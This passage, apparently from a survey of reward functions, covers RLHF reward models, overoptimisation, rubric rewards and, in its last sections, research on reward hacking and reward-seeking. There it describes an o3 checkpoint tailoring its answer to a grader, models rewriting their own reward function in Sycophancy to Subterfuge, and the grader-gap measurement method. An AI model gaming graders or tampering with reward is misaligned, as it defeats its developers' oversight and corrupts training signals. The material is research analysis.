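A better reply is that the nurse is choosing among outcomes that include how the dose was assigned, so "Ann gets the dose after a draw" differs from "Ann gets the dose because the nurse picked her". If the first has a utility of 1.2 and the second has a utility of 1, the draw is worth 1.2 and every axiom holds. But a history records that somebody drew lots and that Ann won, but not the odds. A rigged draw that Ann always wins would also earn 1.2, so an agent trained on this reward would have no reason to keep the draw fair. To prevent this,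 the designer would have to add the odds to what the agent observes.

Redescription also has a more general problem. If a finer description can make any preference satisfy the axioms, the axioms rule nothing out, and the reward hypothesis becomes true of every goal without helping anyone write a reward function. The philosopher John Broome proposed distinguishing two outcomes only when it would be rational to prefer one to the other. This rule keeps the distinction between a draw and a favour, but somebody has to judge which distinctions are reasonable, and that is a moral question the formalism cannot settle.

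Preferences that depend on promises conflict with the fifth axiom. Going to a friend's dinner is better than staying at home if you promised to come, but worse if you promised to stay away because she is planning a surprise for someone. The earlier promise reverses the preference between the two futures, just as the first lamp does. Adding a list of unkept promises to the state is enough to remove the conflict. Accounting for what people deserve requires a longer record, since that depends on what they have done over many years.

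### Several goals at once

A designer with several aims can often give each a weight and add them up. This fails when she wants to maximise one thing while keeping the average of another within a limit. Bowling and colleagues give an example, retold here with a taxi company. A fast trip earns 1 and loses a safety point, and a slow trip earns 0 and gains a safety point. The company wants to earn as much as it can without letting the expected safety score fall below 0.

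| Plan | Expected earnings | Expected safety |
|---|---|---|
| A: toss a coin between fast and slow | 0.5 | 0 |
| B: always fast | 1 | −1 |
| Half the time A, otherwise slow | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Half the time B, otherwise slow | 0.5 | 0 |

The company prefers plan A to plan B because B breaks the limit. When the company mixes each plan with the same chance of a slow trip, the mixture with B is within the limit and earns more, so the company prefers that mixture. This reversal violates the independence axiom.

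Miura proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that using more than one reward extends the range of goals that can be expressed. In the lamp example, one reward could count red lamps and another blue lamps, with a policy acceptable if it earns at least 4 on each. Red–blue and blue–red pass because they earn 5.26 on one reward and 4.74 on the other, while red–red and blue–blue fail because they earn 10 on one and 0 on the other.

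Hamidi and Deacon think biological needs work this way. They accept that having many drives does not by itself refute the reward hypothesis, because a fixed formula can combine the drives into one number. But they argue that each drive sets a minimum instead of something to maximise, which violates independence. Whether a minimum violates independence depends on what it applies to. If an animal needs enough water and enough food at every moment, a reward of 1 whenever it has both and 0 otherwise expresses the goal with a single number. This does not work for the taxi company's limit, which applies to an average over trips, not to each trip. Thirst seems closer to a minimum that applies at every moment.

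Strict priorities are harder to express as a single number. Someone may believe that no amount of money justifies even a tiny risk of killing a person. This violates the continuity axiom, which requires some risk to be small enough to accept. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no single number can represent such an ordering. In practice a designer can come close, since a large enough penalty for deaths will rank any finite set of policies the same way, but she has to raise the penalty whenever the possible gains grow. Few people hold such a strict view, since everyone who drives to work accepts a tiny chance of killing somebody.

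### "Reward is enough"

Vamplew and colleagues were responding to *Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper in which David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made the bolder proposal that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve to maximise reward. In their example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help, and even found a company. If one simple reward in a rich enough world could produce all these abilities, it would not matter that some goals have no reward function. The lamp example therefore does not refute this proposal. It refutes only the version of Sutton's hypothesis in which reward depends solely on the current state and action.

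TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) argues that the claim is too vague to mean much, and that its defenders offered no specific evidence beyond its consistency with known abilities. Any behaviour is consistent with the claim, since whatever an animal does would maximise a reward given for doing exactly that. Vamplew and colleagues add that calling a squirrel a maximiser of "survival" does not help an engineer identify a reward that would make a machine behave like a squirrel. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that reward maximisation does not explain many of the abilities in question, including perception, language and imitation.

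Vamplew and colleagues agree that a single reward could produce knowledge and imitation, but doubt that it could account for all of human language. People use language to pursue several aims at once, such as persuading a friend today without losing her trust. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that a learner that receives only a total cannot prepare for a change in its goals, whereas one that receives each component separately can learn good policies for many possible weightings in advance. They reject the claim by Silver and his co-authors that methods with several rewards are solutions to special cases, arguing that a single reward is the special case in which the number of rewards is one.

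Their mathematical objection is that a weighted sum of rewards can miss good compromises. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two aims. If the weights sum to 1, one of the first two policies always gets at least 5 and the third gets 4, so a weighted sum never selects the compromise. Someone who cares about the lower of the two scores would choose it. However, if only long-run averages matter, tossing a coin between the first two policies gives (5, 5), which beats the compromise on both aims. If the scores of each separate run matter, a designer can include the running totals in the state and give the lower one as a single reward at the end. The objection is therefore strongest against simple weighted sums, though the remedy requires extra memory, as it did for the lamps.

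They also cite biology. Evolution selects for reproduction, but no animal has reproduction as its only motive, and hunger, thirst and pain each guide behaviour at different times. They allow that some brain regions may convert values into a common currency, but argue that the exchange rates shift too much for a single-reward account. Keramati and Gutkin's model produces such shifts from one formula by making reward depend on the state of the body, so shifting rates do not settle whether a single reward is enough.

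Relying on a single reward also raises a safety concern. The pebble collector resembles the superintelligent machine in a well-known thought experiment, which turns everything into paperclips because its only goal is to make them. Vamplew and colleagues propose that designers keep separate rewards for separate aims, let people choose among the available trade-offs, and revise the choice after seeing the results. They concede that a superhuman system might deceive its overseers. Tracking each aim separately would help overseers find out which trade-off went wrong, but it would miss any aim nobody thought of.

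The optimism behind *Reward is enough* has persisted despite these replies. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, Silver and Sutton called in 2025 for systems that learn from their own experience instead of human knowledge, and Silver then left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that by September 2026 the company was valued at $5 billion and was pursuing superintelligence with the methods that had mastered games.

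### Reasons of different kinds

A reward function that ranks actions correctly may still leave out why they are right. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) examine the use of reward functions to express morality. The best policy can represent what an agent ought to do, and a positive or negative reward can represent a reason for or against an action. But the rewards are all of one type, so the function can represent only one kind of moral reason.

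Their main example is a person who has promised to meet a friend for dinner and comes across a drowning child. She ought to save the child. The promise is still a reason to go to dinner, though a weaker one, and it explains why she should apologise afterwards. If saving the child adds 1,000 to the reward and breaking the promise subtracts 5, the total is 995. Maximising reward leads to the right choice, but nobody could tell from the total that she broke a promise.

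An engineer could repair the behaviour by recording the broken promise in the state and rewarding an apology. She could also keep the 1,000 and the −5 as separate rewards and combine them only when the agent acts, which is close to what Vamplew and colleagues recommend. Knoks and Slavkovik's second objection also applies to this repair. Promises, harms and other reasons seem to differ in more than size, so it is doubtful that one can always add them up. Their argument concerns explanation more than behaviour, because a system that can only report that it maximised its reward has not justified its actions. They think people should expect better from a machine that makes moral decisions.

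### Reward as notation

Abel and Ho, who also worked on the 2021 result, suggested another way to look at these disputes in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (September 2026). They compare a reward function to an expression in a language, which has both a form and a meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. A rule, usually the expected discounted sum, combines rewards into returns, and the returns rank the possible policies. The meaning of the reward function is this ranking, which is a preference over policies.

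Different reward functions can express the same goal. Doubling every reward, for example, does not change which behavior is preferred. Ng and colleagues' potential-based shaping is more useful because it adds rewards for progress without changing the best policy. Similarly, eating out less and cooking at home more are nearly the same goal, but the second is easier to plan for because one can start by choosing a dish.

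On this view, the lamp example shows that some meanings cannot be expressed in one particular notation, and Abel and Ho list other notations. Temporal logic can express goals about order and time, such as a requirement that one event always follows another. Strict priorities can express preferences that ordinary reward cannot, but they do not fit the standard method of computing values by working backwards from later states to earlier ones. Ordinary reward is popular largely because it makes that computation easy. A designer can choose a notation that suits the goal and the computation she needs without deciding whether all goals are really rewards.

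The comparison concerns reward as a way to specify goals. It does not cover how well a reward trains a learner, which can differ greatly between two reward functions that express the same goal. It also does not show that an agent trained on a reward function will have the goal that the function expresses.

The meaning of rewards also depends on the rule for combining them, and people may not share the rule that a learner uses. When an owner in Ho's earlier experiments rewards a virtual dog for each correct step, the treats express a preference for pacing back and forth if the dog adds them up, but for walking home if the dog takes each one as evidence of what the owner wants.

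## Reward models learned from human judgements

Every notation on Abel and Ho's list requires a designer to write down her goal, and for many goals nobody can do this. Most people can recognise a good backflip or a helpful answer but cannot define either as a formula over joint angles or words. Engineers therefore ask people to judge examples, then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgements. Its predictions serve as the reward.

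### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this method on simulated robots and Atari video games. To teach a hopping robot to do a backflip, a person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* adds that the researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and that it produced a less elegant flip.

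While the policy acted and learned from the predicted reward, a program chose pairs of clips for a person to compare, and the reward model was repeatedly updated to fit all the comparisons so far. People judged less than 1% of the agents' behaviour, so the reward model had to generalise to the rest.

Predicting people's judgements became harder as the policy improved, because its new behaviour looked less like the clips they had judged. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model sometimes learned only part of what makes play good. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

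### From comparisons to scores

The reward model gives each clip or answer a score r. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns two scores into a prediction:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher, 88% if 2 points higher, and 95% if 3 points higher. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly predicts who will win.

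For each comparison, the training program adjusts the scores to make the person's actual choice more probable. If the person chose A, it raises A's score and lowers B's in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave that choice. A choice that the model gave a 50% chance moves the scores ten times as much as one it gave 95%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since raters make mistakes even when one clip is much better.

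The formula uses only the difference between scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%, and it stays 73% if an engineer adds 10 to both scores. Comparisons therefore cannot show where zero lies, and a score of 12 has no meaning on its own. Engineers choose the zero point for convenience. For the language model InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted the scores so that answers written by people averaged 0. A negative score there means "worse than a typical human answer", but the answer may still be good.

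Raters of language models compare answers to the same question, so their judgements don't determine how scores for different questions relate to each other. An engineer could add 10 to the score of every answer to one question, and nothing to the scores for another, without changing any of the reward model's predictions about which answer raters will prefer. A poem that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily better than a recipe that scores 1.

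The difference between the reward scores of two answers to the same question measures how predictably people prefer one to the other, not how much better it is. Suppose 95% of raters prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, but only 73% prefer sound legal advice to unsound advice, because few of them can spot the error. The score differences are then about 3 and 1, so a model trained on these scores gains about three times as much reward from fixing the spelling as from correcting the advice.

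### How the score reaches a language model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from its language model GPT-3. About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers, which the model learned to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings. A ranking of nine answers provides 36 pairs to train on. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well on the reward model. The contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

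In this last step, the model maximises the score minus a penalty for drifting away from the model that had only imitated the samples:

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the policy in training and π₀ is the starting model. The penalty grows as the policy makes an answer more probable than it was under π₀. With this objective, the best policy gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are two possible answers, equally likely at the start, with scores of 1 and 0. With β = 1, the trained model gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, as often as raters would choose it. With β = 0.1, the penalty is weaker and the model gives that answer more than 99.99% of the time, though raters would still choose it only 73% of the time.

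The reward model scores the answer once, when it is complete, and the episode ends there. The training program then uses the score in a policy-gradient update that makes all the words of the answer more or less probable together. A false sentence in a well-scored answer becomes more probable along with the rest, as a blunder did when MENACE won. The score never appears in the text the model reads and affects the model only by changing its weights.

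Many newer training programs sample several answers to each prompt and use their average reward as the baseline. If two of eight answers earn 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the program makes the two more likely with a weight of 0.75 and the six less likely with a weight of 0.25, before any rescaling. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

The reward model's score is an update signal and also specifies a goal, though only as an estimate. It need not be a motivational target for the language model, just as cans need not be one for the policy-gradient robot. However, a language model can read about its own training and reason about what graders want. The score also has little in common with social reward. The contractor who ranked the answers approved of some of them but was not addressing anyone, and in the last step the reward model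 scores new answers that no person has read.

Ho and colleagues distinguished between learners that treat feedback as evidence and learners that maximise it. Learning a reward model from human judgements uses both approaches in turn. The reward model treats each judgement as evidence about a hidden score. The policy then maximises the model's estimate of that score, so it can exploit the model's errors.

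### Approval, quality or an average

InstructGPT's raters had not written the prompts themselves and had to guess what the writers wanted. Their instructions put helping the user first during training, even when a request might be harmful, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same answer could be rated well at one stage and badly at the other.

The raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of raters in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of other raters 69.6% of the time, so the models had learned preferences that the raters shared. But the raters had all passed OpenAI's screening test, and Ouyang and colleagues say that the method aligns a model with the preferences of these raters and the researchers, rather than with human values in general.

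*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when raters disagree, the standard method implicitly combines their preferences by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each rival a voter ranks below it. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Then A averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points per rater and B averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, so B scores highest although most raters prefer A. If the majority falsely ranked the answers A, C, B, then B would fall to 0.8 and A would win, so raters can have a reason to misreport their preferences.

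The reward model also makes its own mistakes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The score is best understood as a guess at how a rater from a particular group, following particular instructions, would choose. It measures quality only as far as those raters can recognise it and the model has learned what they recognise.

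### Why behaviour does not fix a reward function

An engineer might avoid raters by watching what people do and inferring what they value, but Sennesh and Ramstead (2025) point out in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability* that actions depend on beliefs as well as values. Suppose a commuter rates how much she dislikes getting wet, and carries an umbrella whenever that rating times her estimate of the chance of rain exceeds 1. She carries it if she puts the chance of rain at 50% and her dislike at 4, but also if she puts them at 10% and 20. Someone who sees only that she carries an umbrella can't tell whether she thinks rain is likely or strongly dislikes getting wet.

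Knowing a person's beliefs would not be enough to identify her reward function either. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several reward functions can fit the same data even when the data are unlimited. One source of this ambiguity is Ng and colleagues' shaping rewards, which never change the best policy. Another is that reward can be moved between the possible results of a gamble without changing the gamble's average reward.

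The can-collecting robot illustrates the second source. When it searches on low charge, it is equally likely to find a can (reward 1) or need a rescue (reward −3), so it earns −1 on average. Rewards of 0 for a can and −2 for a rescue would give the same average and the same best policy, which is to recharge. If a better battery cut the chance of a rescue to one in ten, the average would become 0.6 under the original rewards and −0.2 under the alternative ones. The robot should then search on low charge in the first case but still recharge in the second. An observer who had inferred the wrong rewards from the old robot would have seen no sign of the mistake until the battery changed.

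Asking people to compare results directly can distinguish these two functions. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that someone with the original values will prefer a can to a rescue 98% of the time, and someone with the alternative values 88% of the time. The comparisons distinguish them only because people are inconsistent, since both functions would fit perfectly if people always chose the better result.

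Skalse and colleagues stress that ambiguity about the reward function is harmless when every function that fits the data leads to the same result in use. It matters when training takes the policy into situations the data do not cover.

### Pushing a learned reward too far

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimising against a learned reward model. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised against the smaller models while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

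One way to optimise is *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. For this method the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the distance from the original model (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of the logarithm in the drift penalty) and α and β are fitted constants. Taking α = 1 and β = 0.25 for illustration, the gold score peaks at 1 when n is about 150, and by n = 60,000 it has dropped to 0.66. Larger reward models and more data made the decline milder, while fewer than about 2,000 comparisons taught the reward models almost nothing. A drift penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

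Random error explains only part of this. Suppose the predicted score is the true score plus independent noise of equal variance. Then half of any gain in the predicted score is real, and half comes from picking answers whose noise happens to be high, so the true score still rises. For it to fall, the errors must be worst among the answers that optimisation favours.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model produces a good answer (true quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time, and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly, scoring the good one 0.62 and the mediocre one 0.48, but a superficial feature raises the bad answer's score to 0.64. Best-of-n therefore picks the bad answer whenever it appears. A single answer has an average quality of 0.74. With n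 = 4 the average rises to 0.84, because the mediocre answer is rarely the best of four. With n = 100 the bad answer appears in 87% of batches, and average quality falls to 0.47.

Not every flawed reward causes this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a predicted reward equal to the true one plus a constant ranks all answers correctly, however large the constant. Depending on the errors, true quality can rise throughout optimization, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

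Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain from optimisation grows roughly in proportion to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted drift. Optimising is like choosing the best of many random draws. K limits how many draws the policy can choose among, M limits how many it can tell apart, and the expected best of N draws grows only as √(log N). Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 therefore raises √(log M) by only about 40%. It makes sense to increase K about as fast as log M, since drift beyond that adds risk without gain.

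The formula closely fitted the results of their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people. For the smallest reward model, though, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, and they have not yet tested the formula on human judgements.

### Automatic checks and rubrics

Some tasks don't require predicting human approval, because a program can run code against tests or compare a mathematical answer with the correct one, then give a reward of 1 or 0. Language models have improved most through reinforcement learning on such tasks. The check still has to measure the right thing, and engineers often add points for good habits along the way. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which a model earned separate points for searching, giving citations, following a format and being correct. Its reward stayed at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct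 answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, because it had learned to collect the easy points.

Medical advice and essays have no such check. Engineers therefore write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each prompt, and have another language model judge which criteria an answer meets. The reward is usually a weighted sum of these judgements. In one medical training run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the score on separate test questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score climbed to 72%. *Rubric Dropout* proposes leaving out some criteria at random during training.

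*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) traces the problem to the sum itself. The study trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to give medical advice and measured the coverage and appropriateness of its answers. Coverage is the share of points an answer earns on a detailed rubric, the kind of score training aims to raise. Appropriateness depends on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

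| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum of criteria, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When given only the message "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the sum wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral. In a sum, a reminder to drink fluids can add as much reward as the right decision about urgency, and it is far easier to produce. The researchers' edits to the original model's answers showed this incentive before training. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important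 recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

Grouping criteria changes which improvements raise the reward most. Suppose a model earns a group's points only by meeting all three of its criteria, and it independently meets two of them 90% of the time and the hard one 20% of the time. A small improvement on the hard criterion then raises the expected reward in proportion to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while the same improvement on an easy one raises it in proportion to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. With a plain sum and equal weights, both improvements would raise the expected reward equally. The failure clauses cancel a group's points if the answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care.

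The comparison is persuasive because the second and fourth rows used identically worded criteria. Shortening the answers made almost no difference, and a drift penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model learning, much as Gao and colleagues found. Grouping recovered only a third of the loss because the points for different groups are still added together. A model that imitated the dataset's sample answers did better than any of these, with an appropriateness of 66.3, but its performance on medical exam questions fell. In creative and other writing, training on summed criteria raised appropriateness. Language models gave all these scores, so doctors might judge the size of the effects differently.

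### Repairing a reward, and the limits of any proxy

An engineer can write a rough reward function and let people correct it, rather than learn the whole function from people. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) add a learned correction to the hand-written function. After training a policy on the rough reward, they ask people to compare its behaviour with that of a safe reference policy, fit the correction to these comparisons, and repeat.

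Suppose a racing program gets 1 point for every checkpoint and learns to circle through checkpoints for 100 points, when finishing the race earns 20. People prefer the finished race. Either raising the reward for finishing or lowering the reward for circling could fit that preference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering the reward for circling, because hand-written rewards usually go wrong by rewarding something too much. Taking 0.84 off each repeated checkpoint leaves 16 points for circling, and the Bradley–Terry formula then predicts a 98% preference for finishing. On a set of simulated tasks known for reward hacking, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. However, the raters were also simulated and chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, which real raters may not do.

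Philosophers and theorists have asked whether any fixed proxy for a goal remains a good guide under strong optimisation. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth considers a world with amounts x of happiness and y of beauty, limited by 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, where true value is x + y. If we can measure only happiness and we maximise it, x becomes about 4.25 and y becomes 0. True value then falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world began at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it began at (2, 2). Neth concludes that maximising a proxy eventually makes things worse than they were if the world already has some of what the proxy omits and losing all of it would outweigh any gain in the proxy. This condition requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, not numerical amounts of value.

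Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a more pessimistic result about objectives that depend only on outcomes, including those learned from comparisons. They assume that almost all possible outcomes are far worse than the present, and that the agent knows its environment well enough to bring about whichever outcome its objective ranks highest. The designer must then convey an enormous amount of information to keep that outcome acceptable. Each comparison answers one yes-or-no question, so 100,000 comparisons supply at most 100,000 bits. An agent that acts at random is safe in this setting because it lacks the skill to reach the extreme outcomes, and an agent of limited ability can be both safe and useful. The assumptions fit a planner with a fixed objective and great power over the world much better than they fit a model that earns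 one score per answer under a drift penalty.

Neth's most practical suggestion is to optimise a proxy, stop when things start getting worse, and build a better one. This works only if someone notices the decline. In the September rubric study, the coverage score rose over training, and only the criteria held back from training showed that the model's advice had become worse.

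## Language models that reason about how they are graded

The model in the medical study learned to give worse advice without needing to know that a rubric existed. Other language models misbehave because of what they believe about the *grader*, the program or model that scores their answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an unfinished version of OpenAI's model o3 that was asked for an odd number. A stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and gave an even number.

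This transcript was picked as a vivid example, so it does not show how often models behave this way. But the policy-gradient robot had no representation of reward, so it could not have made this mistake.

### Hacking, tampering and seeking

*Reward hacking* means getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend. The program that rode its simulated bicycle in a loop did this without any concept of reward. *Reward tampering* means changing the process that computes the reward, as the can-collecting robot would if it rewired its can counter. A *reward-seeking* model chooses its behaviour because of a belief about what the grader rewards.

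A model can hack its reward without thinking about graders. For example, a coding model may skip difficult tests out of habit. A model can also seek reward without hacking it, for instance by answering honestly because it believes that the grader rewards honesty. Developers would see no problem with its answers until it met a grader that rewarded something else.

### Why reward need not become the goal

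Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that a capable agent trained on reward would not necessarily end up pursuing reward, contrary to what many researchers expected. He suggested replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because reward strengthens whatever thoughts and habits led to it. If you eat pizza with friends and the taste releases reward in your brain, this strengthens the thoughts that came before, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to see my friends". You would become more interested in reward itself only if you had been thinking about your reward circuitry when you chose the pizza.

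Turner also imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. Later the robot works out what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would strengthen its habit of pressing buttons, which its training has given it no reason to want. It also has a reason not to press the button, because if it spent its days doing that, it wouldn't put trash away. Turner thinks people mostly avoid wireheading for the same reason.

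Turner responds to the objection that training selects for high reward by pointing out that evolution did not make reproduction the only thing animals care about. Selection for reward also favours pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching the one red object in its world, training favours pursuing red things as strongly as pursuing reward.

Some learning algorithms provably find the policy with the highest return. But the proofs assume that the agent tries every action or that value spreads back from every state, however remote, and real agents never explore that thoroughly. Turner points out that a person who learned in this way could not avoid drug addiction, since the high value of a drug on the other side of the world would eventually spread back to the states they are in.

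He calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He accepts that some people are like this to a degree, and guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure.

Turner treats reward as an update signal and denies that it specifies a goal or is something the learner is motivated to seek. Denying that reward specifies a goal is too strong, because a reward function still ranks policies, and a designer can use it to state a goal even if the learner fails to acquire that goal.

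### Agents that plan over rewards

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods. The can-collecting robot that planned with a model had reward as its target by construction. Best-of-n selection also targets reward by construction, regardless of what the language model that wrote the answers is like.

The line between model-free and model-based learning is not sharp, because a model-free method can train a network that plans. Suppose an agent chooses between two levers, one of which pays 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the experimenters sometimes swap them. A network with no memory learns to pull the better lever and keeps pulling it after a swap until further training changes its weights. A network that also receives its past rewards as input can learn to detect the swap. If the odds of a recent swap start at 1 to 50, each pull of the usual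 lever that doesn't pay multiplies them by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The odds first exceed even after five such pulls in a row, so a well-trained network switches levers at that point without any change to its weights.

The second network was trained on reward and also uses reward as information when it chooses. This shows that policy-gradient training can produce behaviour that tracks reward, but not that the network's goal is reward itself, because in this task following the reward and finding the lever that gives reward are the same thing.

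### A model that already knows about reward

By December 2025, people were asking Turner whether widespread reward hacking by language models had proved him wrong. He replied that since 2016 the term "reward hacking" had been used both for an AI trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake and for an AI finding an unintended way to complete a task. He said nearly all the observed cases were of the second type, which his essay had not been about.

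He did revise another part of his view. In 2022 he had reasoned that reward-seeking could become an agent's main goal only if it appeared early in training, when the agent would not yet know what reward was. People, for example, come to love their friends long before they hear about dopamine. But a language model learns about reward, graders and misbehaving AI from its pretraining text, before reinforcement learning begins. It may also pick up the stereotype that clever AI systems always seek reward, and apply it to itself.

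Training can make a model think about its grader more often if doing so earns more reward. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 1% of its attempts, that these attempts earn reward 60% of the time and the others 30%, and that each round of training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to how often it earns reward. The odds of thinking about the grader then double each round, from 1 to 99 at the start to 128 to 99 after seven rounds, or 56% of attempts. The share stays at 0 for a robot that starts without the concept of a grader. The model's share would also stay at 1% if thinking about the grader brought no advantage, so its growth depends heavily on how often the grader rewards something other than good work.

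Turner still predicted that ordinary training would not produce a reward optimiser by itself. He would call a model a reward optimiser only if, in varied situations, it chose more reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself. As evidence he cited *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 experiment by Carson Denison and others at Anthropic. They trained models on tasks that allowed increasingly serious cheating, then gave them a chance to rewrite their own reward function. The models did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials, which Turner took as a sign that they did not care about the reward signal. But the experimenters had never rewarded this act, so even a small number of cases shows that some of the earlier cheating carried over.

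### Measuring the grader gap

Turner also wrote that nobody knew how to reliably test why an AI had acted as it did. A reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Reading the model's reasoning helps only a little. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training) discussed graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is not a reliable test either, because the model may suspect it is being tested. In one transcript, the model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that.

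In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, published a method that does not rely on the prompt. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and textbooks that presented a preference as established fact. One copy's documents might report that OpenAI's graders favour double quotation marks in computer code while its leadership favours single ones, and a second copy's documents would report the reverse. Both kinds work equally well in Python. The documents never showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the copies could not imitate one.

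The *grader gap* is the difference in behaviour between the two copies:

grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

Here f is a feature such as double quotation marks, ¬f is its opposite, G is the grader and D is a competing authority such as the model's developers. The first term is how often f appears in programs written by the copy that believes G prefers f and D prefers ¬f. The second term is the same rate for the copy with the opposite beliefs. If the first copy uses double quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 50%, the gap is 30 percentage points. A model that tends to use double quotation marks and ignores both authorities has a gap of 0, and one that follows D has a negative gap.

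The documents give a competing authority the opposite preference because a model can infer that one authority shares another's preferences. In an early trial, the researchers took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it that European law required a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must want to obey the law, and adopted the style. When the preferences are opposite, a model that follows the grader can't be doing so because it inferred that users or developers want the same thing.

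The study mostly reports gaps in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a rate already near 0 or 100% has little room to move. On this scale, rises from 50% to 73% and from 95% to 98% both count as about 1.

### The gap in o3

The researchers measured the gap at four checkpoints in a training run that used reinforcement learning to improve o3's abilities, without safety training. They used three features of coding style and four authorities (the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law). This gave six pairs and required 36 retrained copies of each checkpoint, which they tested on 14 sets of coding tasks.

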